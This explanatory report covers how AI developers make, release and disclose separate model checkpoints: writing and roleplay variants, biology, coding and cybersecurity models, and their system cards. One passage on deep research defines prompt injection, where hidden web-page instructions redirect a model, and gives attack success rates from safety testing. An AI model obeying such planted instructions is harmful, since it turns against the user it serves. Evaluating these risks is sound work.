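# Separate model versions for particular domains such as writing, and how developers disclose them

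## What a separate checkpoint is, and what counts as evidence of one

A large language model produces text using a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts gradually. Developers save the weights at intervals during training, and each saved set is a checkpoint. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, sell their models under short product names. A name often refers to one set of weights, as most customers assume, but a developer can also keep several checkpoints behind one name or sell one checkpoint under two names. It can also tune a checkpoint for a single kind of work, such as fiction, biology or computer security, without naming it.

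A novelist with a subscription may wonder whether the company has a better prose model that it isn't selling. More seriously, safety testers worry that the model on sale has different weights from the one in the published tests.

### From one base model to many checkpoints

Training runs in stages, and each stage starts from the weights produced by the previous one. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) treats training as a sequence of phases, which can be written as θᵢ = Train(θᵢ₋₁, Dᵢ), where θᵢ is the weights after phase i and Dᵢ is the data used in that phase.

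Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing power. The model starts from random weights and learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. K2-Horizon, a set of six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, is a useful example because its developers published nearly everything about how they trained it. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) reports that the largest model, with 375 billion weights, was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens. It was then trained on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more selective data, with more code, reasoning and long documents. Developers often call this second stage midtraining, though the term has no standard definition.

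Pretraining produces a base model. It continues text fluently and contains most of the final product's knowledge, but it makes a poor assistant until post-training turns it into a good one. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model to reproduce worked examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and each update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The order of these stages varies. The K2 Team put reinforcement learning first and finished its largest model with supervised fine-tuning. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which covers another fully open model, describes supervised fine-tuning first, then training on pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning.

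The formula also allows branches. A developer can train one θ separately on general conversation and on short stories, producing two checkpoints with a common parent. The K2 Team trained five experts from a single midtraining checkpoint, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while declining to answer when unsure, and then merged them into one model. *K2-Horizon* lists 380 public checkpoints across its six models, 68 of them under the name of the largest. Most are snapshots from the middle of a training run rather than models people would want to use.

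Developers also continue training models after release and swap in newer checkpoints, sometimes with a date in the name. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the older identifier `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` refers to one dated snapshot, while the shorter `claude-sonnet-4-5` points to the newest dated snapshot. From the 4.6 generation onwards, Anthropic dropped the dates and tied each name to one fixed snapshot. OpenAI, by contrast, regularly replaces the snapshot behind the name `chat-latest`. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists replacements on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026 but doesn't describe what changed in the weights.

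A model family is the set of models that a developer releases under one name and generation. These models may or may not share weights. A domain variant is a released checkpoint with extra post-training for one kind of work. An internal specialist is an unreleased checkpoint that a developer trains on one domain, either to teach a general model or to merge into one.

### How a product can change while the weights stay the same

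Everything around the weights that affects behaviour is configuration. It includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer places ahead of the user's words), the amount of reasoning the model may do before it answers, the tools it can call, the software that routes requests, and the filters that block some of them. Anthropic tells its customers that the weights behind an identifier never change, but that the router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic around them can, and that such updates occasionally alter behaviour a little. (Anthropic itself uses "configuration" more narrowly, for settings that it promises to hold fixed along with the weights.)

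A product can write noticeably better than a similar one without having its own weights, because a different system prompt is sometimes enough. In January 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant, a ChatGPT model, more conversational, and attributed the change to the system prompt in the heading of its *Model Release Notes* entry. Nineteen days later, a second entry announced "more measured and grounded" responses from the same model, but OpenAI did not explain what it had changed. The second change also reached the API, where businesses run the model with their own system prompts, so new weights seem the more likely cause. That is a guess based on one detail in a release note, though, and ordinary users had even less evidence.

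A longer reasoning budget can have much the same effect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists one default snapshot with five levels of reasoning effort, from low to max. The earlier o3-pro, released in June 2025, used "the same underlying model as o3" but reasoned for longer. OpenAI reported that expert reviewers preferred it to o3 in every category they tested, including writing help. A customer could fairly have called o3-pro the better writing model, even though it was not a separate checkpoint.

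A router is good evidence that a product uses more than one set of weights, but it is no evidence that one of them is for fiction. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the name covered a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them according to the type and difficulty of the conversation. The *GPT-5 system card* labels the two models `gpt-5-main` and `gpt-5-thinking`, and describes mini versions that took over once users reached their usage limits. The models differed in speed and depth of reasoning, and OpenAI presented none of them as a writing model.

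Two products can use the same weights with different safeguards. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have different names and customers but "identical model weights", according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic said the same of version 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Some users have mistaken the effects of safeguards for a change in weights. They thought the earlier Fable 5 had become less capable, but according to paddo's *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026), a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to another model.

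A general model can also get better at prose. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) called GPT-5 the company's "most capable writing collaborator yet", and OpenAI now sells GPT-6.1 Terra partly for "clear, natural writing". A developer can improve a model's writing by adding more stories and examples of editing to the general training mix. The resulting model has new weights, but every customer gets the same ones, and there is no separate version for writing.

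Product names are a poor guide to whether a model is a separate checkpoint, meaning one with extra training for a particular domain. In November 2026 OpenAI released `gpt-6-cyber` and `gpt-6.2-astra-healthcare`, which have similar names. OpenAI had described the previous Cyber model as "purpose-trained", but its healthcare entries pair existing models with a harness (the software around a model) for clinical questions and a special index of medical sources for web searches.

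### An invented example

Suppose a developer, Halden, trains a base model and makes three checkpoints from it. Checkpoint A is a general assistant, which Halden sells as Halden 3. Checkpoint B is A trained further on short stories and editors' judgements of them. Halden offers it in its writing app through a button labelled Story Mode. Checkpoint C gets extra training to produce the friendly, neatly formatted answers that people tend to vote for. Halden never sells C, but enters it on a public leaderboard where visitors compare two anonymous answers and pick one.

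| Who is looking | A, the general release | B, the fiction version | C, the leaderboard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user | A product named Halden 3 | A button, and livelier stories | A high rank next to the name Halden 3 |
| An outside tester | An identifier that accepts test prompts | Stories unlike A's, for no visible reason | Answers during the voting, and no access afterwards |
| A regulator with only the published documents | A full set of safety tests | Nothing, unless Halden chose to list B | Nothing |

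If Story Mode instead sent A a page of style instructions and didn't use B, the user would still have the same button and might get equally lively stories. A tester could learn something by writing a style prompt for A and checking whether its stories become indistinguishable from Story Mode's. If they do, a prompt could explain the difference, but if they don't, either B exists or Halden may just write better prompts than the tester. A regulator with the power to demand training records could settle the question quickly, because the records would include a training run if Halden had made B, but not if it had only written a system prompt.

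### Trained, released, disclosed

In the original story, Halden has trained three checkpoints and put two on sale, and the public knows of one. Training, release and disclosure are separate. A checkpoint is trained if it exists on the developer's disks, whatever happens to it next. It is released if customers or the public can download it or use it through a product. It is disclosed if the developer has told someone outside the company that it is a distinct set of weights. Disclosure ranges from a bare mention to a full account of the training and tests.

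Separate checkpoints exist in most of the possible combinations of disclosed or undisclosed and sold or unsold. Anthropic, for example, discloses that its training process also produces a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards, which it does not sell. It adds that outside testers may receive iterations with harmlessness training, without it, or both, and that the results in its card come from the final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise.

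On 6 June 2025, OpenAI announced that it was withdrawing a snapshot of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had found a rise in flagged content. The release notes list the withdrawal but not the deployment, so their readers might never have heard of the snapshot if OpenAI hadn't withdrawn it.

### What counts as evidence

Downloadable weights are the best evidence, since anyone can compare two files directly. Most commercial models' weights can't be downloaded, so outsiders have to rely on the developer's release notes, system cards and technical reports, leaderboard records, statistical comparisons of outputs, and legally required disclosures. A specific written statement, such as Anthropic's that Fable and Mythos share their weights, is much stronger evidence than an adjective in a product announcement, because customers and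 regulators can hold the company to it.

Test scores can differ even when the checkpoint is the same, so a difference does not prove that there are two. In September 2026 OpenAI revised the health results in the system card for GPT-6 Astra because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluations, so the change in scores did not come from the weights. Three days later it fixed an image encoding fault that had worsened the performance of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and advised customers who use images to rerun their own evaluations. Neighbouring scores in one chart can also belong to different checkpoints. The K2 Team notes that the scores of its two mid-sized small models on two benchmarks come from later checkpoints, which it had trained further to stop them repeating themselves in loops.

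A developer that announces no domain variants may still have made some. In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) audited the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 disclosure requirements. They warn that a score of zero means insufficient disclosure, not that the developer never did the thing in question. Their audit covers only pretraining, but the same caution applies to domain variants, perhaps more strongly, because documentation is not steadily improving. Scores fell in 11 of their 24 comparisons between successive releases and rose in six. There is also direct evidence that developers have tested variants and kept them private. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how companies could test several private versions on a public leaderboard and publish only the best.

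New checkpoints also take little time to make compared with the base model they start from. All post-training for the K2 Team's largest model took 13.3 days, including 4.7 days for the reinforcement learning that produced the five experts. A lab with a finished base model could make a fiction specialist on a similar schedule, then decide not to use it and never announce it.

The lack of an announcement is therefore stronger evidence against a commercial product than against an internal checkpoint. A company selling a fiction model would want writers to know about it, so if it hasn't announced one, it probably isn't selling one. It has no such reason to mention a specialist model it uses internally or a variant it tried and dropped, so outsiders can infer almost nothing about those from the lack of an announcement.

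## Writing models that developers have announced or released

A French developer and a Chinese developer have each sold a separate model for fiction and roleplay. OpenAI said in March 2025 that it had trained a model that was good at fiction, but it doesn't appear to have released it under a separate name or said what happened to it. Since then, OpenAI has relied on its general models for prose, and its chief executive has admitted that the results have been uneven.

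### The model Sam Altman described in March 2025

On 11 March 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the company had "trained a new model that is good at creative writing", though he wasn't sure how or when it would be released. TechRadar's *ChatGPT wants to write your next novel* reproduced the post. Altman had asked the model for a metafictional short story (one that reminds readers it is fiction) about AI and grief, and he posted the result. The narrator is a chatbot, and a woman called Mila spends a month talking to it about Kai, the partner she has lost. The story ran to 1,172 words, according to The Week's *OpenAI's new model is 'really good' at creative writing*. Altman said it was the first time a piece of AI writing had really struck him.

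Readers were divided over the story. TechRadar's writer thought it was definitely better than the one GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model, wrote from the same prompt, but wondered why anyone would want AI to attempt fiction at all. The comparison was informal and used only one prompt, which Altman had chosen, and the public could not test the model on others.

The Decoder's *OpenAI has trained a language model specifically for creative writing* and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI takes aim at authors with a new AI model* both presented the model as built for creative writing. Altman had written only that it was good at creative writing, which could also be true of a domain variant, an early checkpoint of the next general model, or an experiment with a new way of scoring prose during reinforcement learning. His uncertainty about how to release it slightly suggests that the model was outside the normal product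 line, because OpenAI already had a routine way of releasing general models.

The March model may have been GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. It can't have been GPT-4.5, which had already come out in February. In August the newsletter Every republished Purohit's *Can AI Write Creatively?* (2025), an essay prompted by Altman's post, and its editors added that they couldn't tell whether the March model was GPT-5 or something OpenAI never released. OpenAI didn't mention the March model when it announced GPT-5, but it did make strong claims about verse, including that GPT-5 could sustain unrhymed iambic pentameter more reliably.

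OpenAI may have reused the model's training data or scoring method in GPT-5 and its successors, as a lab would normally do after a successful experiment, but it doesn't appear to have confirmed this. Lawsuits may also have influenced what OpenAI did with the model, though this too is speculation. The Decoder pointed out that numerous authors were suing OpenAI for training on their books without permission. A product advertised for fiction would have been unlikely to placate them.

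### Mistral Small Creative

The French developer Mistral released Mistral Small Creative in December 2025 and described it as a small model fine-tuned for creative writing, roleplay and chat.

Mistral has disclosed very little about how it made the model. It describes the training data only as "curated data", which could mean published novels, roleplay transcripts, stories written by a larger model or some mixture of these. The model's name suggests that Mistral started from a checkpoint of Mistral Small, its general small model, but the documentation doesn't name a parent model. Without knowing the parent, customers can judge the model's stories but can't give both models the same prompts to see roughly what the fiction training changed.

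Mistral gives no test results either, only a performance rating shown as a row of lightbulb icons. The model has a context window of 32K tokens, or about 24,000 English words, which is enough for several chapters but not for a typical novel. Mistral also lists question answering over documents, batch processing, structured output and function calling (letting the model call other software), most of which have little to do with fiction.

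Mistral deprecated the model on 31 March 2026, less than four months after release, and told customers to use Ministral 3 8B, a small general model, for new projects. It gave no reason. Demand may have been low, or the newer general model may have written about as well with less trouble. The recommendation suggests that Mistral considered a general model an acceptable substitute, though it had to recommend something and had no other fiction model to offer.

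### MiniMax M2-her

MiniMax's *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live* is the fullest public account of a commercial roleplay model. MiniMax is a Chinese developer whose apps Talkie and Xingye let people chat with fictional characters. It released M2-her for such chats in January 2026. According to *MiniMax M2-her*, the model's listing on the marketplace OpenRouter, customers can label some messages as group conversation and supply sample lines for both sides. Customers can use the sample lines to show the model how a character talks instead of describing it.

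MiniMax found that when it swapped the model behind a character in its apps, long-term users often felt that the character's voice was wrong, even if the company considered the new model better. Some complained on social media, and others switched back to the previous version. People who have spent months with one character evidently notice a change of model, at least when it changes the style.

The training had two stages. In the first, MiniMax generated a large amount of artificial dialogue. It drew descriptions of characters and users from a library of more than a million, then had two models talk to each other, one playing the character and the other the user. Both came from a pool of internal specialist models that MiniMax had fine-tuned on different styles of text. MiniMax might pair a wordy, literary model with a terse, casual one, which produced more varied dialogue than either would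 alone.

At each turn the models wrote several candidate replies, a reward model scored them, and the pipeline kept the best. A planning module steered the plot and mood. Another model periodically reviewed the latest stretch of dialogue and rewrote it to remove contradictions or restart a stalled plot, so that early mistakes didn't accumulate. MiniMax also sampled evenly across types of character, because the popular types would otherwise have dominated. At one point its starting data contained so many domineering chief executives that it would have biased the model towards aggressive personalities.

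The second stage used reinforcement learning from human feedback. A large team of annotators used the deployed models inside the product, as ordinary users would. MiniMax collected their likes and dislikes, their requests for a new reply and the length of their sessions. Session length predicted satisfaction well, while the number of turns was noisier. The company filtered these signals heavily and threw out cases in which people enjoyed a reply that was broken but funny. It also stopped each training run early, because the model tended to overfit by the second pass through the data and could settle into a few safe patterns. It then put the new model into the product and repeated the process.

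Each round of this loop produces another checkpoint, so the name M2-her could refer to several sets of weights. MiniMax doesn't say which checkpoint it sells to outside developers or whether people using its apps get the same one. It also doesn't say which checkpoint it started from. The name suggests one from its M2 family, whose main models are for coding, search and office work, but that family includes several possible starting checkpoints.

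#### What MiniMax's own benchmark found

MiniMax tested M2-her on its own benchmark, Role-Play Bench, which counts errors and doesn't try to measure literary quality. The company reasoned that readers disagree about what makes a reply good but mostly agree on what makes one wrong. Its example is a *tsundere*, a stock character who hides affection behind coldness. Asked "Do you like me?", such a character could blush and deny it or snap that the user is annoying, but a simple "Yes, I really like you" would be out of character.

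MiniMax prepared 100 character settings in Chinese and 100 in English. Each model played both the character and the user for 100 turns, and MiniMax repeated every setting three times. (It gives the total as 300 conversations, which fits 100 settings better than 200, so the figure may be for one language.) A judge model then scored only the character's side, under three headings:

- *Worlds* covers consistency. Models lost marks for giving one character another's lines, or for letting two people chat normally after they had said goodbye and walked apart.
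- *Stories* covers variety and plot, including repeated phrasing, stagnation and twists that come from nowhere.
- *User Preferences* covers the conversation itself, such as whether the model speaks on the user's behalf or leaves nothing to reply to.

M2-her came first overall and first on Worlds, but fifth on Stories, the score of the three that is closest to what a novelist would mean by writing. The four models that beat this specialist on Stories apparently included some that Google and Anthropic sell as general assistants. MiniMax credited Gemini with a rich vocabulary, Claude with steady plots and Doubao, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, with vivid expression. It described its own model's style as plain and natural.

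The first-place result is somewhat suspect because MiniMax chose the settings from its own library, defined the errors, calibrated the judge to its own standards, and had trained M2-her towards the same three goals. MiniMax did check whether M2-her's built-in feature for suggesting users' replies might have made it better at playing the user. It reran the test with one fixed model in that role and got similar results, but this doesn't address the other problems. The fifth-place result is easier to believe, since the company had no reason to make its own model look worse.

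MiniMax's stronger argument for M2-her is its performance in long conversations. MiniMax reports that most models wrote noticeably worse after about 20 turns, and that their replies grew longer as they lost track of the conversation. M2-her maintained its quality better and kept its replies short, which MiniMax had specifically trained it to do. A specialised model may therefore be useful for a character who must remain recognisable over 100 exchanges, even if a general model would write a better short story.

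M2-her may also be worth having because it is cheap. OpenRouter lists it at $0.30 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, while *Introducing GPT-6-Astra* lists OpenAI's flagship at $10 and $50. Chat software commonly resends the earlier conversation to the model with each new message, so the cost of a long roleplay adds up quickly. The developer of an app with many users could sensibly choose M2-her even while believing that a flagship model writes better.

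### Companies that sell to writers

Smaller companies also sell writing models. Writer, which serves businesses, has one called Palmyra Creative. Sudowrite, whose customers are mostly novelists, has Muse, and NovelAI runs its own storytelling models. Hobbyists also fine-tune models on fiction, using weights that anyone can download. These fine-tunes often keep part of the original model's name, which can make them look like the developer's work. They are not evidence that the developer made a fiction version itself.

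Sudowrite offers general models alongside its own. Sudowrite's *New AI Model* (5 September 2026) announced the addition of GPT-6 Astra, recommending it mainly for keeping a story consistent across chapters and for following the Story Bible, where writers keep the facts of their fictional world. The company called its early tests of the prose "promising" and found that the model sounded a bit more human than earlier GPT models, but said it still had a lot to learn about how Astra handled long fiction. Its strongest praise was for following instructions, which OpenAI had emphasised for technical work, so general training can evidently help novelists with parts of the job that have little to do with style.

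### OpenAI's general models

OpenAI had already promoted one general model partly for its writing. When it introduced GPT-4.5 in February 2025, it said the model felt more natural to talk to and was useful for improving writing, according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. Six months later, OpenAI named writing, coding and health as three of ChatGPT's most common uses and offered GPT-5 for all of them.

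OpenAI's evidence for the three uses was uneven. It reported that GPT-5 scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test built from real software problems, and 46.2% on the hard version of HealthBench, a health test that uses criteria written by physicians. For writing, it reported no score and printed samples from GPT-5 next to samples from GPT-4o. This was a fairly easy comparison for GPT-5, since GPT-4.5 was newer than GPT-4o and was the model OpenAI had recommended for writing.

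The weakness of relying on one model became clear with GPT-5.2. At a developer town hall in January 2026, someone told Altman that users found its prose "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with GPT-4.5's. "I think we just screwed that up," he replied. According to Search Engine Journal, he said OpenAI had put most of its effort into intelligence, reasoning, coding and engineering, and that with limited bandwidth it sometimes focused on one thing and neglected another. Futurism's *Regression to Mean* reported the same remarks.

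Altman's answer at the public event was about the company's effort, so it doesn't prove that training a model on code damages its prose. A team that focuses on coding can let the writing slip even if the two skills don't compete inside the model's weights. Controlled experiments can separate these explanations.

Altman's answer is better evidence on whether OpenAI had a separate writing model. If the company had kept a current one ready for ChatGPT, it could have sent writing requests to that model while it fixed GPT-5.2. Altman instead said he hoped later versions of GPT-5 would write much better than GPT-4.5. He also expected general-purpose models to matter most in future, and thought that a model built for coding should still write well.

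Subscribers who preferred the older prose could still use GPT-4.5 through ChatGPT's settings until 27 June 2026, when OpenAI withdrew it along with other older models that had limited usage. Some people may have used GPT-4.5 as a writing model, although OpenAI had released it as a general one. Few people were choosing it by the time it was withdrawn, but an option hidden in the settings was never likely to attract many users.

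In March 2026 OpenAI replaced GPT-5.2 Instant, its everyday model, with one that it called a "stronger writing partner". The announcement, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), includes a poem by each model about a Philadelphia mailman on his last day before retirement. The older model's mailman trembles "from the tenderness of leaving". The newer model's mailman walks past a chipped blue rail and a dog waiting at a gate, carrying "other people's news". OpenAI preferred the second poem because it builds emotion through observed detail. Many readers would probably agree, but OpenAI chose the prompt, picked the two poems and judged them itself. It measured factual errors much more carefully, reporting for instance that the new model hallucinated 26.8% less on high-stakes questions when it could search the web. It gave no comparable figure for prose, and it admitted that ChatGPT's style in some languages,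 including Japanese and Korean, could still sound stilted.

In May 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant's answers easier to read, with fewer long or bullet-heavy responses. The same update removed canvas, a separate workspace for writing and coding, from the GPT-5.5 models and moved its functions into the chat as "writing blocks" and "code blocks". Writing blocks are part of the interface and don't imply a separate writing model. In autumn 2026 OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise Edu Release Notes* introduced GPT-6.1 Terra as a model for a range of tasks, listing writing after visual reasoning and computer use.

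ChatGPT's selectable personalities look more like separate versions, and OpenAI did train for them. GPT-5 launched with four, named Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI's investigation found that it had a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit partly to training for the Nerdy personality, in which the company had unknowingly given high rewards for metaphors involving creatures. The habit spread beyond that personality, which suggests that the personalities shared weights, although the Nerdy personality's answers could instead have entered the training data for other models. In either case, a developer that rewards one style for one group of users can change how the model writes for everyone.

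OpenAI describes no writing-specific model in its ChatGPT release notes from May 2025 to August 2026. This is some evidence that it didn't release one, because it uses the same notes to announce variants for other work. For example, when OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex for coding in September 2025, it told users to keep using the ordinary GPT-5 for everything else. The notes don't show whether OpenAI uses specialist models internally, or what Anthropic, Google or xAI have done.

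## Released versions for research, coding, cybersecurity and biology, and what their safety documents say

OpenAI has released separate models for web research, coding, computer security and biology, many of them with a safety document. Neither Mistral nor MiniMax appears to have published one for its fiction model. OpenAI's documents are good evidence of where a variant came from. They can also show which tests OpenAI ran on the variant and which results it carried over from the general model the variant was built from.

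A system card is a developer's report on a model's safety tests and safeguards, and an addendum extends an earlier card to a variant or an update. OpenAI's cards include ratings under its Preparedness Framework, a company policy on capabilities that could cause severe harm. The framework now covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with thresholds called High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), a model is High in biology if it could help novices create known threats, and Critical if it could help an expert develop new ones.

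### GPT-Rosalind-5.5

OpenAI released the first GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery, in April 2026. Ars Technica's *OpenAI starts offering a biology-tuned LLM* (2026) reported that most science models from other large technology companies take a more generic approach. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) reported that the model beat GPT-5.4 on six of the 11 tasks in LABBench2, a benchmark of research skills. The announcement describes OpenAI's checks on customers but doesn't mention a system card.

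GPT-Rosalind-5.5 followed on 3 June, this time with a ten-page card. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company "incrementally trained" the model from GPT-5.5, its flagship at the time, on life-science data and also trained it not to refuse sophisticated biology queries. The model is therefore a clear example of a domain variant with a known parent. OpenAI doesn't disclose how much data it used or what kind of training it did.

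The version number appears in the card but not in the product announcement, OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*, which calls the June model GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI had used the same name for the April model, so within two months the name referred to two sets of weights.

The card compares the new model with its parent on ten tests. The first four in this table measure what OpenAI calls beneficial capabilities, and the other six measure risk. The scores are percentages.

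| Test | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicinal chemistry | 27.5 | 25.1 | not given |
| Genomics | 21.6 | 20.4 | not given |
| Applied life-science research | 63.4 | 58.8 | not given |
| Labwork Bench (real laboratory protocols) | 63.2 | 55.8 | not given |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published protocols) | 36.4 | 37.3 | 36.7 |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished protocols) | 53.3 | 44.1 | 49.6 |
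| Biorisk knowledge | 81.1 | 78.3 | 81.7 |
| Virology troubleshooting | 51.2 | 53.7 | 55.3 |
| Protein binding | 3.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| DNA design | 13.6 | 13.8 | 16.5 |

The gains on the four beneficial tests, all designed by OpenAI, range from 1.2 to 7.4 points, which is fairly modest for a model built for this work. The new model also used fewer tokens on three of the tests. The reduction on genomics was 31%, which may matter more to a laboratory than the 1.2-point gain. On applied research it used about 3% more tokens. The product announcement reports the three reductions but not the increase.

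The biggest gain over GPT-5.5 was on TroubleshootingBench. Scientists with PhDs wrote out 52 laboratory procedures they had personally used, then described errors and the failed results for the model to diagnose. Labwork Bench measures a similar skill by asking how changes to a protocol affect the experiment. OpenAI treats Labwork Bench as a test of benefits and TroubleshootingBench as a test of risks, but a model that is better at explaining failed experiments will help both drug companies and would-be poisoners.

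OpenAI wrote that the model matched or exceeded GPT-5.5 on every risk test except virology, but its own tables also show slightly lower scores on ProtocolQA and DNA design. The differences are trivial (one prompt out of 550 on DNA design), so this looks like a careless summary rather than an attempt to hide anything. The model scored far below OpenAI's level of concern on the two tests with explicit thresholds, which were 50% for protein binding and 80% for DNA design.

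OpenAI rated the model High in biology and chemistry, but below Critical. It had also treated GPT-5.5 as High, though some of the two models' scores differed.

The card gives much less detail outside biology. OpenAI says it omits those results because the model's other capabilities are comparable to GPT-5.5's and the model receives the same safety training. It found cybersecurity capabilities "at or below the level of GPT-5.5" but gives no scores. For AI self-improvement, it relies entirely on its assessment of GPT-5.5, which had not reached the High level.

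OpenAI also doesn't report how often GPT-Rosalind-5.5 refuses malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon, though it says it trained the model to refuse them. Readers would want this result most, because OpenAI deliberately changed when the model refuses. The model has to answer difficult questions from legitimate virologists and still recognise the few requests it should turn down, and the card contains no test of whether it can.

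### Relying on the parent's results

In effect, OpenAI justifies leaving out tests by arguing that the parent model's assessment can also apply to the variant. This argument has four premises, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

1. OpenAI tested the parent well enough to know its risks. Readers need the parent's card, with results from the checkpoint that OpenAI went on to train.
2. The extra training didn't add dangerous abilities outside the chosen domain. The best evidence would come from repeating the parent's tests, or a sample of them, on the variant.
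3. The extra training didn't weaken the parent's safe behaviour. Capability scores can't show this, so OpenAI would need to test refusals and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).
4. The variant's users and safeguards make harm no more likely than the parent's do. Readers need to know who gets access and which safeguards OpenAI has removed.

If all four hold, the parent's results are a good enough guide to the variant outside its domain, so OpenAI can reasonably skip the tests there.

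OpenAI defends its decision on self-improvement by saying that the extra biology data was unrelated to self-improvement, but what matters is the skills the model learned from that data. In the genomics test, an agent has to plan an analysis, check the quality of the data, build models and make corrections. A person who became more efficient at this would probably also be a little more useful in an AI laboratory. Still, the model gained only 1.2 points on that test, while OpenAI compares High self-improvement capability to giving each of its researchers a strong mid-career assistant. It seems unlikely that this training raised the model to that level unless GPT-5.5 was already very close.

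The premise about safe behaviour has less support. "The same model-level safety training" could mean that OpenAI repeated the safety training after the biology training, or only that the new model started from weights that had already been through it. OpenAI says that its cybersecurity model "inherits" GPT-5.5's safeguards, which suggests the second reading. In that case, the biology training came last and could have weakened the effects of the safety training. Researchers have tested this possibility directly by fine-tuning models.

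OpenAI says far more about access. It reviews each applicant's mission, proposed use and internal governance, runs extra checks on businesses, and requires customers to restrict the model to staff who need it. It can also withdraw access. In exchange, it doesn't use the automated monitors that block unsafe answers in real time on its more widely distributed flagship models, though classifiers can still flag activity for review.

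This trade-off is a sensible way to protect against strangers with bad intentions. It protects less against a malicious employee at an approved company, so OpenAI also asks customers for controls on insider risk. It does not protect against a model that misbehaves without anyone asking it to. The conditions can also change after OpenAI has written the card. The card describes a limited research preview, but on 11 September OpenAI ended the preview and opened GPT-Rosalind to eligible organisations worldwide.

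The inheritance argument for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is probably sound for capabilities, since the training was narrow and the gains were small. Outsiders have to trust OpenAI that it also holds for behaviour. A single table comparing the two models' refusals would have helped a great deal.

OpenAI published the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) for the next version on 30 October. It is somewhat fuller than the June card and gives cybersecurity and AI self-improvement their own sections instead of covering them in the introduction. OpenAI kept four of the six biology risk tests and replaced the other two, on protein binding and DNA design, with four new ones, including a screen of how coronaviruses enter cells. Replacing tests makes sense when the old ones are no longer informative, but it also makes it harder to compare one version with the next.

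### Deep research and the coding models

OpenAI built deep research, a ChatGPT feature that browses the web and writes long reports, on an early version of o3. It released the feature in February 2025, about two months before o3 itself, so deep research had no o3 system card to rely on. During those two months, this domain variant was the only version of o3 available in a product.

OpenAI trained the model by reinforcement learning on browsing tasks it had created for research. Some tasks had definite answers, and others came with a marking guide that a second model used to grade the response. OpenAI also reused safety data from o1, an earlier reasoning model, and added new data about browsing.

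The resulting card is much broader than GPT-Rosalind-5.5's. OpenAI tested for disallowed content, jailbreaks, privacy, bias and hallucination, as well as the capabilities in its Preparedness Framework. Some tests were new, because browsing creates risks that a chatbot without web access doesn't have. One outside tester used deep research to find the social media channels of a group with a history of promoting violence, a risk that a general model's existing tests would probably have missed.

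Another such risk is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page and the model follows them instead of the user's. OpenAI tested the released model and another checkpoint that it disclosed but never sold, a research-only version without the additional safety training. Text attacks succeeded 1.5% to 4% of the time on the research-only version and at most 0.5% of the time on the released one. Image attacks succeeded 5% to 19% of the time on the research-only version and at most 2.6% of the time on the released one, although each of the image figures comes from fewer than 40 attempts.

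The comparison also shows how much post-training can change a model's safety, even when both versions do the same job. This is a reason to retest behaviour after any further training.

OpenAI has published full cards for some of its coding models and addenda for others, with no obvious pattern, so a document's title is a poor guide to how much OpenAI tested the model. ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' web pages, has a copy of OpenAI's safety page that lists full cards for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.3-Codex but addenda for GPT-5-Codex and GPT-5.2-Codex. A full card does not consistently mark a bigger change from the parent model. It does to some extent for GPT-5.3-Codex, which had no general reasoning model of the same generation whose card OpenAI could extend, but the general GPT-5.1 models had only an addendum while GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a full card.

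OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.4 Thinking as the first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cybersecurity capability, and says that these built on the approach OpenAI had used for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI therefore developed the safeguards for a specialist model before adapting them for a general-purpose one, which reverses the usual order. The card uses GPT-5.2 Thinking as the main baseline because no GPT-5.3 Thinking exists.

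### Cybersecurity models and who can use them

OpenAI released four cybersecurity models in 2026. The first, GPT-5.4-Cyber, came out in April, and users had to apply for access. The AI Track's *OpenAI Launches Daybreak Cybersecurity Platform as a Rival to Mythos* described the second, GPT-5.5-Cyber, as the most permissive level of access, intended for work such as penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses).

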